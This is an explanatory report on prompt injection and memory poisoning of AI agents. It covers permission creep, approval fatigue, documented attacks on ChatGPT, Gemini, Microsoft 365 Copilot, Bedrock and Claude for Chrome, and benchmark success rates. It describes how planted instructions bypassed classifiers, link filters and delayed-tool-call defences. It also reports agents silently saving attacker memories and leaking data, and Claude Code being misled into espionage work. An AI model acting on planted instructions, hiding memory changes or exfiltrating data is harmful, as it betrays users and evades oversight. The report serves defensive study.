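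Newer models may be less susceptible to persuasion. In the same team's preliminary study, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% on GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning step. But that study also used a milder request, so the smaller effect on newer models can't be attributed entirely to the models themselves.

None of these experiments compares how an agent responds to a request after a long, friendly but otherwise uninformative history with how it responds to the same request from a stranger. Without that comparison, the claim that familiarity itself makes models careless is a guess. There is better evidence that appeals to an earlier agreement work, which suggests the more specific worry that an agent may treat consent to one thing as consent to another.

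### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Formal permissions accumulate because an allow-list grows whenever the user adds a rule, and a rule normally stays in force until someone removes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of the company's coding agent had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for general-purpose programming tools such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

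Users usually have innocent reasons for loosening an agent's permissions. For example, a developer who is tired of approving test scripts might let the agent run Python without asking. The agent can then run any Python program, including one it wrote because of a stranger's message. The stranger needs no relationship with the agent or the developer to exploit a permission that the developer granted for other work.

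Software that approves actions on the user's behalf can also mistake past consent for permission to do something new. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, in effect a second model, that decides whether Claude Code may run a command. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. The error resembles the one that Boots provoked on purpose, although no attacker was involved here.

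### The user's habit of approving

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" when people see so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention. It first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it was reporting 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are capable of saying no. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a routine command.

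A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits approval fatigue. It has nothing to do with trust in an outsider, since the testers didn't deal with one. But the decline is less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned when the dangerous prompt appeared. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake wouldn't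 harm them, and might have been more careful with their own files.

Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, its automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but notes that auto mode failed to block 11% of the dangerous commands. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans, and many users therefore now see far fewer prompts than the testers did.

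Users' habits also change over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. It adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise in sessions without approval may be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

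Users may interrupt an agent more often without being better protected against attacks. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include suspicion of an outsider. People interrupt when the work is visibly going wrong, but a delayed attack may leave the work looking fine, as with the tidy expense summary that named the wrong company.

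## What has happened to real products, and how did their makers respond?

Since 2024, researchers have planted false memories in ChatGPT and Gemini, extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email, and opened the windows of a flat through a calendar invitation. These were demonstrations, and the researchers usually told the maker before publishing. There is much less evidence of real attackers doing the same. The clearest cases are businesses promoting their own websites and an espionage group that was itself a customer of the AI company.

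### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

Soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, found that a web page could make the chatbot save invented facts about the user. He reported this in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

A month later he sent OpenAI a more alarming version, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The user has ChatGPT's Mac app read an untrusted page once, and the page makes ChatGPT save a standing instruction. In every later chat, ChatGPT sends the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker.

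The application leaked the data by automatically loading images from the attacker's server. Rehberger had reported this method in April 2023. OpenAI added a check to the web version that December, but the Mac application came out later without effective protection. OpenAI stopped the leak there in September 2024, but Rehberger warned that attackers could still plant memories through web pages and documents.

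Google's Gemini generally does not call sensitive tools while it is processing untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this defence by delaying the tool call until the user's next turn. A user asks for a summary of a document, and hidden text in the document leaves a conditional instruction in the conversation to save a false memory. When the user next replies, Gemini mistakes the reply for consent and saves the memory, which lasts into other sessions. The defence fails because it applies only while Gemini is reading the document.

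Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, over a year after he had reported the underlying technique. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low, but did not rule out a fix. The low rating is partly justified, because the victim has to give Gemini the document and keep talking to it, and Gemini displays a notice with a link when it saves a memory. Rehberger counters that the effect on an individual could still be serious. Techzine reports that Google responded similarly to an earlier attack. The company restricted the links that Gemini could display, which blocked the known route for sending out stolen data, but did nothing further about the injection or the delayed tool call.

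### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security startup Aim Security, found an attack that required less action from the victim. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that an outsider only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The email's instructions caused Copilot to put sensitive information into the address of an image in its answer, and the employee's browser sent the information out when it tried to load the image.

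"Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open the email or click a link, although somebody still had to ask Copilot a question. The attack did not need a memory feature because the mailbox stored the email until someone asked a suitable question, which could have been days later.

Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier checked incoming content for injected instructions. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from elsewhere. Copilot also normally cited the material it had used, which might have alerted the employee, but the email suppressed the citation.

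Each safeguard checked a different part of the attack. The classifier checked the email but not the employee's later question, and the browser checked only a request to an approved Microsoft address. Ravia argues that the real warning sign was how the parts were connected, because an email from outside the company was directing what Copilot did with the company's internal data. He calls this an "LLM scope violation".

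The leak could have included anything in Copilot's context, such as the chat history or documents it had retrieved. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first partial fixes to April 2025 and the full fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. The flaw became public on 11 June, when Fortune published Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) and Microsoft's advisory identified the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

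Reddy and Gujral slightly overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being weaponised to steal data from a production AI system. No customer is known to have lost data, and Rehberger had made ChatGPT leak conversations the year before. Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was the first attack of this kind to need no particular action from the user is easier to defend.

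### Calendar invitations that opened windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) shows the same weakness in assistants people use at home, with 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile applications and on Google Assistant. An attacker sends the victim an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation with instructions in its title or subject line. When the victim asks about the week's events, the assistant reads the title and can then misuse its other tools.

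Some attacks affected only the calendar, where Gemini deleted events. Others reached different applications and devices, making Gemini turn on a boiler, open windows, start a Zoom call that filmed the user, and open a web page that revealed the user's location. The attacks that started other applications worked only on Android, because they relied on permissions that Android gives the assistant.

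Several of these attacks waited for an ordinary reply from the user before taking effect, as Rehberger's had. One also split a data leak across two invitations. The first influenced Gemini's answer, and the second made Gemini open the resulting link. This is a composed attack against a commercial product, though each invitation still contained instructions that a good filter might have caught.

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google then required confirmation for more kinds of sensitive actions, tightened its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers for injected instructions. Google says these changes reached all users before the findings became public.

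Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high or critical risks. After considering Google's changes, they rated the remaining risk between very low and medium. These ratings are structured judgements about likelihood and harm, not attack success rates. Google says it reran the original attacks with many variations and confirmed that its defences held, but its statement gives no figures. Google also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had carried them out on its products.

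### From a web page into memory, and from memory into email

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that spread from a web page to an agent's memory and then to a later session. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers, and turned on its memory. Bedrock uses a language model to summarise each session and can keep the summaries for up to a year.

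In the demonstration, a victim gives the assistant a link to the attacker's page. The page contains hidden instructions aimed at the summariser that runs after the conversation, so nothing unusual appears in the conversation itself. The summariser copies the instructions into its summary. When the victim comes back several days later to book a trip, Bedrock places the summary among the agent's system instructions. The assistant makes the booking correctly but also sends the details to the attacker.

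Amazon replied that customers could easily prevent this by switching on Bedrock's guardrails, which look for prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left them off and used Amazon's standard prompts unchanged. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can stop this attack and says Bedrock itself was not at fault. The demonstration is therefore good evidence about a minimally protected agent, but provides little evidence about one with the guardrails on.

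*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, also discusses ChatGPT's memory. It describes attacks that Radware reported to OpenAI on 26 September 2025. By then, users could connect ChatGPT to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and other services. In response to the earlier leaks, OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address supplied by someone else, and from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service.

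Radware found a way around the first restriction. The second restriction covered only one order of events, so ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connected service. In the demonstration, the user shares a file whose contents cause ChatGPT to save a rule to memory. From then on, before answering any message, ChatGPT reads an email from the attacker and follows the instructions in it. Deleting the file after the first chat would remove neither the rule nor the email.

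Radware also used the attack to change a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice. In another variant, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker's server, which sent the same attack to those addresses. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December.

Around the same time, Tenable's *HackedGPT* described seven further weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which could expose a user's memories and chat history.

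### The findings of 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four pieces of research from about ten days in July 2026 that broke AI agents in different ways, from poisoning a memory to forging a mouse click.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes the memory attack. CybersecAsia's *Just a single malicious email can poison your AI agent’s memory* (2026) dates the paper to 6 July. The researchers ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and gave it a test mailbox with four unread emails, one of them from an attacker posing as the agent's owner. The user asked the agent, through the chat service Discord, to summarise anything important. The agent summarised the three genuine emails but did not mention the attacker's, whose contents it had saved in the user's permanent profile.

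Discord showed the agent's messages but not its tool calls or its changes to files, so the user could have noticed the new memory only by looking at the session record or the profile. A Gemini user at least gets a notice. This was one successful run chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often the attack works.

The forged click affected Claude for Chrome, the browser extension that lets Anthropic's model work in web pages. In May 2026, Anthropic had responded to an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, by stopping other browser extensions from sending Claude arbitrary requests. They could still start any of a fixed set of built-in tasks. Researchers at Manifold Security then found that Claude for Chrome did not check whether the click that started a task came from a person. The Hacker News (2026) reported that another extension could therefore start tasks that read the user's Gmail, latest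 Google Doc and calendar.

Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) reported on 20 July that the flaw was still there eight versions later. The attack requires a malicious extension that can already run code on Claude's website, so it is much harder to start than an email attack. By default, the user also has to approve the task, but the request would be for one of Claude's own standard tasks, which a user might well approve without much thought. People who had turned on "Act without asking" would not see the request at all.

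Unlike the earlier flaws, this one doesn't require the attacker to fool the model. Conventional code accepts the click and could also check it. But the attacker gains similar authority, because an extension with access to one website can reach the logged-in user's mail, documents and calendar.

Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a longer route on 4 November 2026. Claude Dispatch lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. A malicious extension that controlled the Claude website could use Dispatch to run code on that computer or any other signed in to the same account, so a compromised browser at home could affect an office laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman, whose company sells security for browser extensions and agents, objects that this is not enough, because other Claude features also let a web page direct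 an agent on the user's machine.

### What the fixes changed

For the cases with known dates, makers typically took three or four months from the report of a working attack to the fix.

| Product and attack | Reported to the maker | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Mac, leak through memory | June 2024 | September 2024 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Gemini, calendar invitations | 22 February 2025 | Before publication in August 2025 |
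| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Claude for Chrome, forged click | 21 May 2026 | Still open on 20 July 2026 |

Customers could do little before the makers fixed the flaws. Ravia believes no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented EchoLeak. But Microsoft and OpenAI run these services themselves, so they could fix most of the flaws without waiting for customers to install anything.

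Makers have mostly blocked the route that a particular attack used to send data out, and researchers have then found another. OpenAI restricted images in 2023, extended the protection to the Mac application in 2024 and later restricted changes to web addresses, yet Radware still got data out in 2025. Outside content could also still write to ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger reported this in May 2024, and Radware did it with a shared file sixteen months later.

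Blocking the routes by which data can leave is still worthwhile. Software can check where an image comes from far more reliably than a model can judge whether a sentence is an instruction. A planted memory also does less damage if it cannot be used to send data out, although the altered medical history showed that it can still do some. Google's confirmations are broader because they apply to a sensitive action whatever caused it, but they depend on users reading the request, so approval fatigue weakens them.

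### Whose problem is it?

Makers and researchers disagree about whether these attacks count as security flaws. The classification affects who handles a report and how urgently, and whether the finder gets paid.

OpenAI's first response to Rehberger treated false memories as a problem with the model's output, like a wrong or offensive answer. That position is defensible if the only result is misinformation, but it became hard to defend once the same kind of memory could send a copy of every later conversation to an attacker. OpenAI did fix that version. But both reported attacks began by planting a memory, so a company that waits for someone to demonstrate data theft may leave attackers able to take the same first step again.

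Google's response has varied by product. It accepted the calendar findings through its reward programme for AI vulnerabilities and made the response a priority. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of the browser agent as "known issues" in Antigravity, its coding tool. This made reports of those issues ineligible for rewards while Google worked on a fix.

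A company has a sensible reason for such a rule, since it gains little from paying for the same discovery many times. By adopting the rule, it also admits that the flaw exists. But "prompt injection" covers many different attacks. A researcher who finds a new route from a web page to a user's files has found something the company may not know, even if the first step is familiar, and the rule gives that researcher less reason to report it.

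Amazon responded by pointing to configuration, including the guardrails that Unit 42 had left off. It gave a similar answer about AgentCore, its newer platform for running agents. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, Unit 42 reported in April 2026 that AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically created permissions covering the customer's whole account. Any agent with those permissions could read and poison the memory of every other agent in the account. Amazon replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system".

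The toolkit would be safer if it started with narrow permissions and let customers widen them. Amazon is right that its customers decide what their agents may do, and a provider cannot know which permissions each business needs. But people build on starter kits because they want something that already works, and permissions chosen for convenience during testing can easily remain in the finished product. A developer who wants each agent to have its own memory would have to know that the toolkit had connected them.

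Aim Security, Radware, Palo Alto Networks and Forever (Weizman's company) all sell protection against the kinds of attack they publicise, which is a reason for some caution about their claims of how widespread or unprecedented the danger is. It is no reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since OpenAI's bug-reporting contractor reproduced Radware's attack and Microsoft patched the flaw Aim reported.

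### Attempts outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) has published the best evidence of outsiders trying to poison assistants' memories in ordinary use. In February 2026, it described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

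Over 60 days, its researchers found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons were already available, and were marketed to website owners as a way to improve their chances of appearing in AI answers.

This method differs slightly from the indirect injections above because the assistant receives the company's words as if the user had typed them. Even a system that records the source of every memory could therefore attribute this one to the user, who clicked the button but agreed only to a summary.

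Microsoft counted links but did not measure whether they altered assistants' memories or recommendations. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviour reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor because of a planted memory is hypothetical. The researchers looked only at links in email traffic, so they would have missed buttons that people encountered while browsing. The figures therefore show that ordinary companies are trying this, but not how many assistants it has influenced.

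Microsoft's response included prompt filters, separation of user instructions from outside content, and a page where Copilot users can inspect and delete saved memories. It also published searches that security teams can use to find the links in their organisation's email and Teams messages. The searches work because the promotional prompts contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source". They would not find a false memory that arrived in an ordinary document.

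The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 caused more serious harm, but it was the other kind of attack, in which the customer is dishonest. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The operators told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences. They split the intrusion into small technical tasks that seemed harmless out of context, and Claude did most of the work with only occasional human decisions.

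Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

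## How often does planted content survive and change later behaviour?

Attacks demonstrated on real products don't show how often planted content survives and changes what an agent does, because a demonstration only has to work once. Published rates range from a few per cent to nearly 100%, partly because researchers can measure different things: how often an agent saves the content, retrieves it later, acts on it, or does all three.

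### Following planted content from session to session

*MemoryDojo* (November 2026) measures each step separately. It contains 155 trajectories, each a series of ordinary tasks in up to four domains: office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Each task runs in a new session, and only the agent's memory and the applications' state carry over. The researchers add the attacker's text to a single tool result, normally in the first session, then let the agent continue. The attacker's goals, such as transferring $10 to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel, are mild stand-ins for real harm. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora.

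The storage rate is the share of runs in which the memory contains the planted content after the session where the agent read it. A language model judges this, counting paraphrases and fragments as well as exact copies. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which the memory system returns at least one entry with the planted content. The task rate is the share of later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The trajectory rate is the share of runs in which the agent does so at least once.

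The task rate follows from two other numbers. If *R* means that the memory system returned planted content in a session, and *B* means that the agent did what the attacker wanted, then

P(*B*) = P(*R*) × P(*B* | *R*)

This holds as long as the agent never carries out the attacker's goal in a session without *R*, as one would expect if the planted text can reach later sessions only through memory. The published figures are consistent with this. For Letta, 72.21% × 64.06% ≈ 46.26%, and for Graphiti, 30.61% × 30.41% ≈ 9.31%. The storage rate isn't a separate factor because the retrieval rate covers every later session, including those in runs where the memory system saved nothing.

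These are the results for trajectories within one domain, using a version of the attacker's text that the researchers had tuned to each memory system:

| Memory system | Storage rate | Retrieval rate | Attacker's goal carried out, given retrieval | Task rate | Trajectory rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.85% | 93.37% | 47.13% | 44.01% | 70.97% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.61% | 30.41% | 9.31% | 30.11% |
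| Letta | 95.70% | 72.21% | 64.06% | 46.26% | 50.54% |
| Mem0 | 77.42% | 71.65% | 29.33% | 21.02% | 39.78% |
| Memora | 98.92% | 92.81% | 32.07% | 29.76% | 66.67% |

### Why equal storage leads to unequal harm

Four of the five systems stored the planted content in more than 95% of runs, yet their task rates range from 9.31% to 46.26%. Much of the difference comes from what each system returns when the agent starts a new task. Graphiti keeps the full text of each session, but its searches return short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the store held the attacker's text word for word, but none of the returned facts included it. A-MEM searches notes that can keep much of the original session. Memora extracts facts but links each one to the session it came from, so a search that finds a harmless fact can also return the attacker's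 text. Mem0 loses more of the planted content during storage, because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and sometimes leaves out the attacker's text.

Letta also has a small core memory that goes into every prompt, whatever the task. As a result, planted content in Letta tended to affect either most of a trajectory's later tasks or none of them. Letta and A-MEM have similar task rates, but the attacks on Letta succeeded in 328 later tasks across 47 trajectories, while those on A-MEM succeeded in 312 across 66. That is about seven tasks per affected trajectory for Letta and fewer than five for A-MEM. The average trajectory had fewer than eight later tasks.

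Agents don't always act on the planted content they retrieve, and models differ widely in how often they do. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent's model, Letta returned planted content in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15.09% of them. With GPT-5.4 mini, the rate at which the agent acted on planted content was 0.28% with Graphiti and 48.66% with Memora. These figures are a poor guide to which model is safest, because the researchers had tuned the planted text using GPT-5.6 Luna and changed the agent's model and the memory system's model together.

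A test that stopped after the first session would also have been misleading. With the tuned text and Letta, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 25.81% of the sessions where it first read the text and in 46.26% of later tasks. The later rate was higher for all five systems with the tuned text and lower for all five with the untuned text, so an attack's immediate success is a poor guide to its delayed success.

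Tuning was also associated with more copying. With Letta, the share of affected sessions in which the memory returned both the original entry and later copies rose from 20.98% to 52.93%. *MemoryDojo* suggests that several matching entries may be more persuasive because they look like an established practice. That is plausible, but the causation could easily run the other way, since acting on planted content itself creates new memories.

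### Mixed tasks and a fuller memory

These trajectories favour the attacker in two ways. Every later task belongs to the same domain as the attack, and the memory is empty when the attack arrives. *MemoryDojo* relaxes both conditions. In one set of 31 trajectories, tasks from all four domains alternate. In another set, the same tasks follow about 50 harmless conversations that the memory system has already processed.

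| Memory system | Mixed tasks: task rate | Mixed tasks: trajectory rate | With earlier history: task rate | With earlier history: trajectory rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.24% | 46.77% | 4.66% | 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 2.73% | 25.00% | 1.54% | 12.90% |
| Letta | 14.29% | 37.90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.43% | 32.26% | 2.58% | 21.77% |
| Memora | 8.44% | 60.48% | 5.32% | 45.16% |

Part of the drop with mixed tasks occurs because most of the later tasks are unrelated to the attack. The researchers ran each trajectory four times, once for each domain's attack, so only about a quarter of the later tasks were in the attack's domain. Letta's task rate was 38.06% within that domain and 6.37% outside it. The memory returned the planted content almost equally often in both cases (57.78% and 54.96%), but the agent was much less likely to act on it during an unrelated task, such as comparing hotels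 when the planted instruction was about bank transfers.

The history affects retrieval more than it affects whether the agent acts on what it retrieves. For Memora and A-MEM, the retrieval rate for planted content fell by over 30 percentage points because the history contained many other memories that could be retrieved instead. When the memory system returned the planted content, the agent acted on it about as often as before.

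Letta went from the highest task rate to zero. It still stored the planted content in 95.97% of runs, but its retrieval rate fell from 55.66% to 7.94%. This is probably because the user's real history had already filled the core memory, which Letta adds to every prompt, so the attacker's text seldom got in. Another test fits this explanation. Planting the text halfway through a single-domain trajectory instead of at the start reduced Letta's task rate from 46.26% to 6.65%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.02% to 25.00%. An attack on a newly installed agent may therefore be far more dangerous than the same attack a few months later, but only with some kinds of memory. The zero also doesn't show that Letta is immune, because with no successes in 124 runs, the true trajectory rate could still be as high as about 3%.

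Memora's two figures with the earlier history have different denominators: 5.32% is a share of later tasks, and 45.16% is a share of runs. The 31 trajectories, run four times each, make 124 runs with 2,596 later tasks in total. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 138 of those tasks (5.32%), which were spread across 56 runs (45.16%). Affected runs averaged between two and three such tasks, while all runs averaged 21 later tasks.

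A small risk per task adds up over a long run. If every task had carried the same independent 5.32% risk, about 59% of runs of these lengths would have contained at least one success. The observed trajectory rate of 45.16% is lower, so the successes were somewhat clustered, but far less than Letta's. Which rate matters more depends on the harm. The trajectory rate is the better guide if the attacker needs to steal a password only once, while the task rate is better if each success costs the user another $10.

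### Requests that resemble the planted memory

The gap between related and unrelated tasks is even wider in chat assistants that store facts about their users. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied delayed attacks on such assistants, called sleeper memory poisoning. Its 700 test cases combined false memories with documents from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 cases, the attack aimed to change what the assistant said or believed about the user, and in the other 200 it aimed to change what an agent did.

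Six models that controlled their own memory stored false memories about the user in 64.2% to 99.8% of cases. For false memories aimed at the agent's actions, the rate ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4.

The researchers then tested the agents in new conversations, half of them on a topic related to the false memory and half on an unrelated one. For false memories meant to change an agent's actions, a separate model that searched the memory returned the false entry for 94–98% of related requests and 13–18% of unrelated ones. Agents with the false memory in their prompt acted on it in 60–89% of related tasks and 6–17% of unrelated ones.

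The figure of 60–89% in the paper's abstract excludes every case in which the model refused to save the memory, so it is not the success rate of the whole attack. The researchers tested the later steps separately, with the same number of cases for each model, so that a model which rarely stored anything would still give usable results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false memories but, in related tasks, acted on 60% of those it received, so the whole chain would succeed about 4% of the time (6.5% × 94% × 60%). When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the steps, success for agent actions ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% in related tasks and was at most 5.0% in unrelated ones.

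The part of the system that writes memories can matter more than the model the user talks to. In a smaller test, Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model read the user's question and the assistant's reply and decide what to save, without seeing the document. Averaged over six assistants, the storage rate was 24.3% when Claude Haiku 4.5 made that decision and 63.8% when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did. A company could therefore change its exposure a good deal by replacing the component that writes memories.

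The team also tried some of the attacks on live products, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the weakness exists outside the laboratory set-up. The 96% figure isn't an overall success rate, because the researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already worked, and they checked whether the memory was saved, not whether it changed later behaviour.

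### Whether the later task gives the attack an opening

A planted instruction to copy emails to a stranger has no effect in a session where the agent sends no email. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead a tester. In the first of four sessions, the user asks the agent to look up the organisation's compliance rules and save them. The collection it searches contains a false rule about forwarding email. Two ordinary sessions follow, and in the fourth the user asks for a draft of a project update.

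Leong ran this test 410 times on 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seven models sent the email to the attacker's address in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. The other eleven never did, including GPT-5.4, which had the attacker's address in memory in all 40 of its runs but sent nothing.

GPT-5.4 hadn't emailed anyone in the earlier runs, because the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied nothing to put in it. Those runs therefore don't show that it recognised the rule as suspicious. When Leong changed the last request to include the project news and ask the agent to send the update, GPT-5.4 copied the attacker on the email in 20 of 20 runs. The attack also worked on two other models that had no successes in 40 earlier runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

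This exploratory follow-up changed two things at once by giving the agent both content to send and permission to send it. The results still show that a model can score zero because of the choice of task. They don't show that the other eight models with no successes would also fail under these conditions, because Leong didn't test them. Some of those models had a better reason for scoring zero. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never tried to save the rule and explicitly declined to in eight of ten runs.

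The outcome also varied with what the agent stored. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the email went to the attacker in 11 of the 17 follow-up runs where the memory held a plain forwarding instruction, and in none of the 23 where it held a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no record of the address. This is a correlation, since a model that writes a cautious note may also act more cautiously for other reasons. It is still a reason to be careful with storage rates, because a measure that counts every memory containing the attacker's address would count a warning about the attacker as a successful attack.

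*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which a web agent reads the attacker's text on one website and acts on it during a later task on another. For example, a seller's product page might cause the agent to post a favourable review when the user next asks it to browse a forum. The study used about 280 pairs of related tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site.

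The agent's memory in this study was the raw record of the earlier task. For the main results, the researchers put that record, including the attacker's text, straight into the prompt for the second task, so storage and retrieval always worked. Even so, the highest success rate was 32.5%, for GPT-5 mini, followed by 23.4% for GPT-5.2 and 19.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate check, agents browsed the first site freely and came across the attacker's text in only 58.5% to 77.7% of cases, and the success rate for GPT-OSS-120B fell to 13.5%.

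The 32.5% came from tests with faulty tools, in which Zou and colleagues made the agent's browser drop 40% of clicks, scroll the wrong way and scramble typed text. The attack's success rate against GPT-5 mini rose from 3.6% to 32.5%, and they conclude that frustrated agents are easier to manipulate. A simpler explanation for at least some of the increase is that the attacker's text applied only if the agent was having trouble, so the faults also supplied the condition for the attack. The agents were also allowed 37 steps instead of 15, which gave them more opportunities to go wrong. The study gives results with faulty tools only for this text, so it can't separate the effect of frustration from the effect of meeting the text's condition.

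### Why the published rates differ so much

The studies start and stop at different points in the attack, so their rates measure different things. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, an emailed attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Anthropic's agent software with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Study | What the test supplies | What counts as success | Success rate |
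|---|---|---|---|
| *MemoryDojo*, GPT-5.6 Luna | The agent reads the attacker's text once | The agent carries out the attacker's goal in a later task | 0–46.26% of tasks |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, last step only | The false memory is already in the prompt | The agent acts on it in a related task | 60–89% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, all steps | The agent reads the attacker's document | It stores, retrieves and acts on the memory in a related task | 3.0–66.0% |
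| Zou and colleagues | A record with the attacker's text is already in the prompt | The agent opens the attacker's link on another site | 0–32.5% |
| Leong, request for a draft | The user asks the agent to save rules, one of them false | The agent emails the attacker | 0–100%, depending on the model |
| *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* | The agent reads the attacker's email | It stores the memory, doesn't reveal this to the user and later acts on it | 71.4% and 87.5% |

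The email study has the strictest definition of success in the table but some of the highest rates, partly because of how the researchers chose their cases. They started with 200 false memories, placed each one directly in the agent's storage and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. This makes sense for comparing attacks, because memories that never work don't help distinguish between them. But it leaves out cases where a real attack would fail because the planted memory had no effect.

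The choice of models has a similar effect. Besides the 29 commercial models, Leong tested nine open-weight models, and without a defence the attack succeeded in 319 of 360 runs, or 88.6%. It succeeded in all 40 runs on seven of the nine models and in 39 on an eighth. Leong had chosen these nine from a screening of 18 because the attack had worked on them, which was necessary for testing defences. The screening also found four models that stored the instruction but never acted on it, and two that never stored it. The 88.6% therefore overstates how vulnerable open-weight models are in general.

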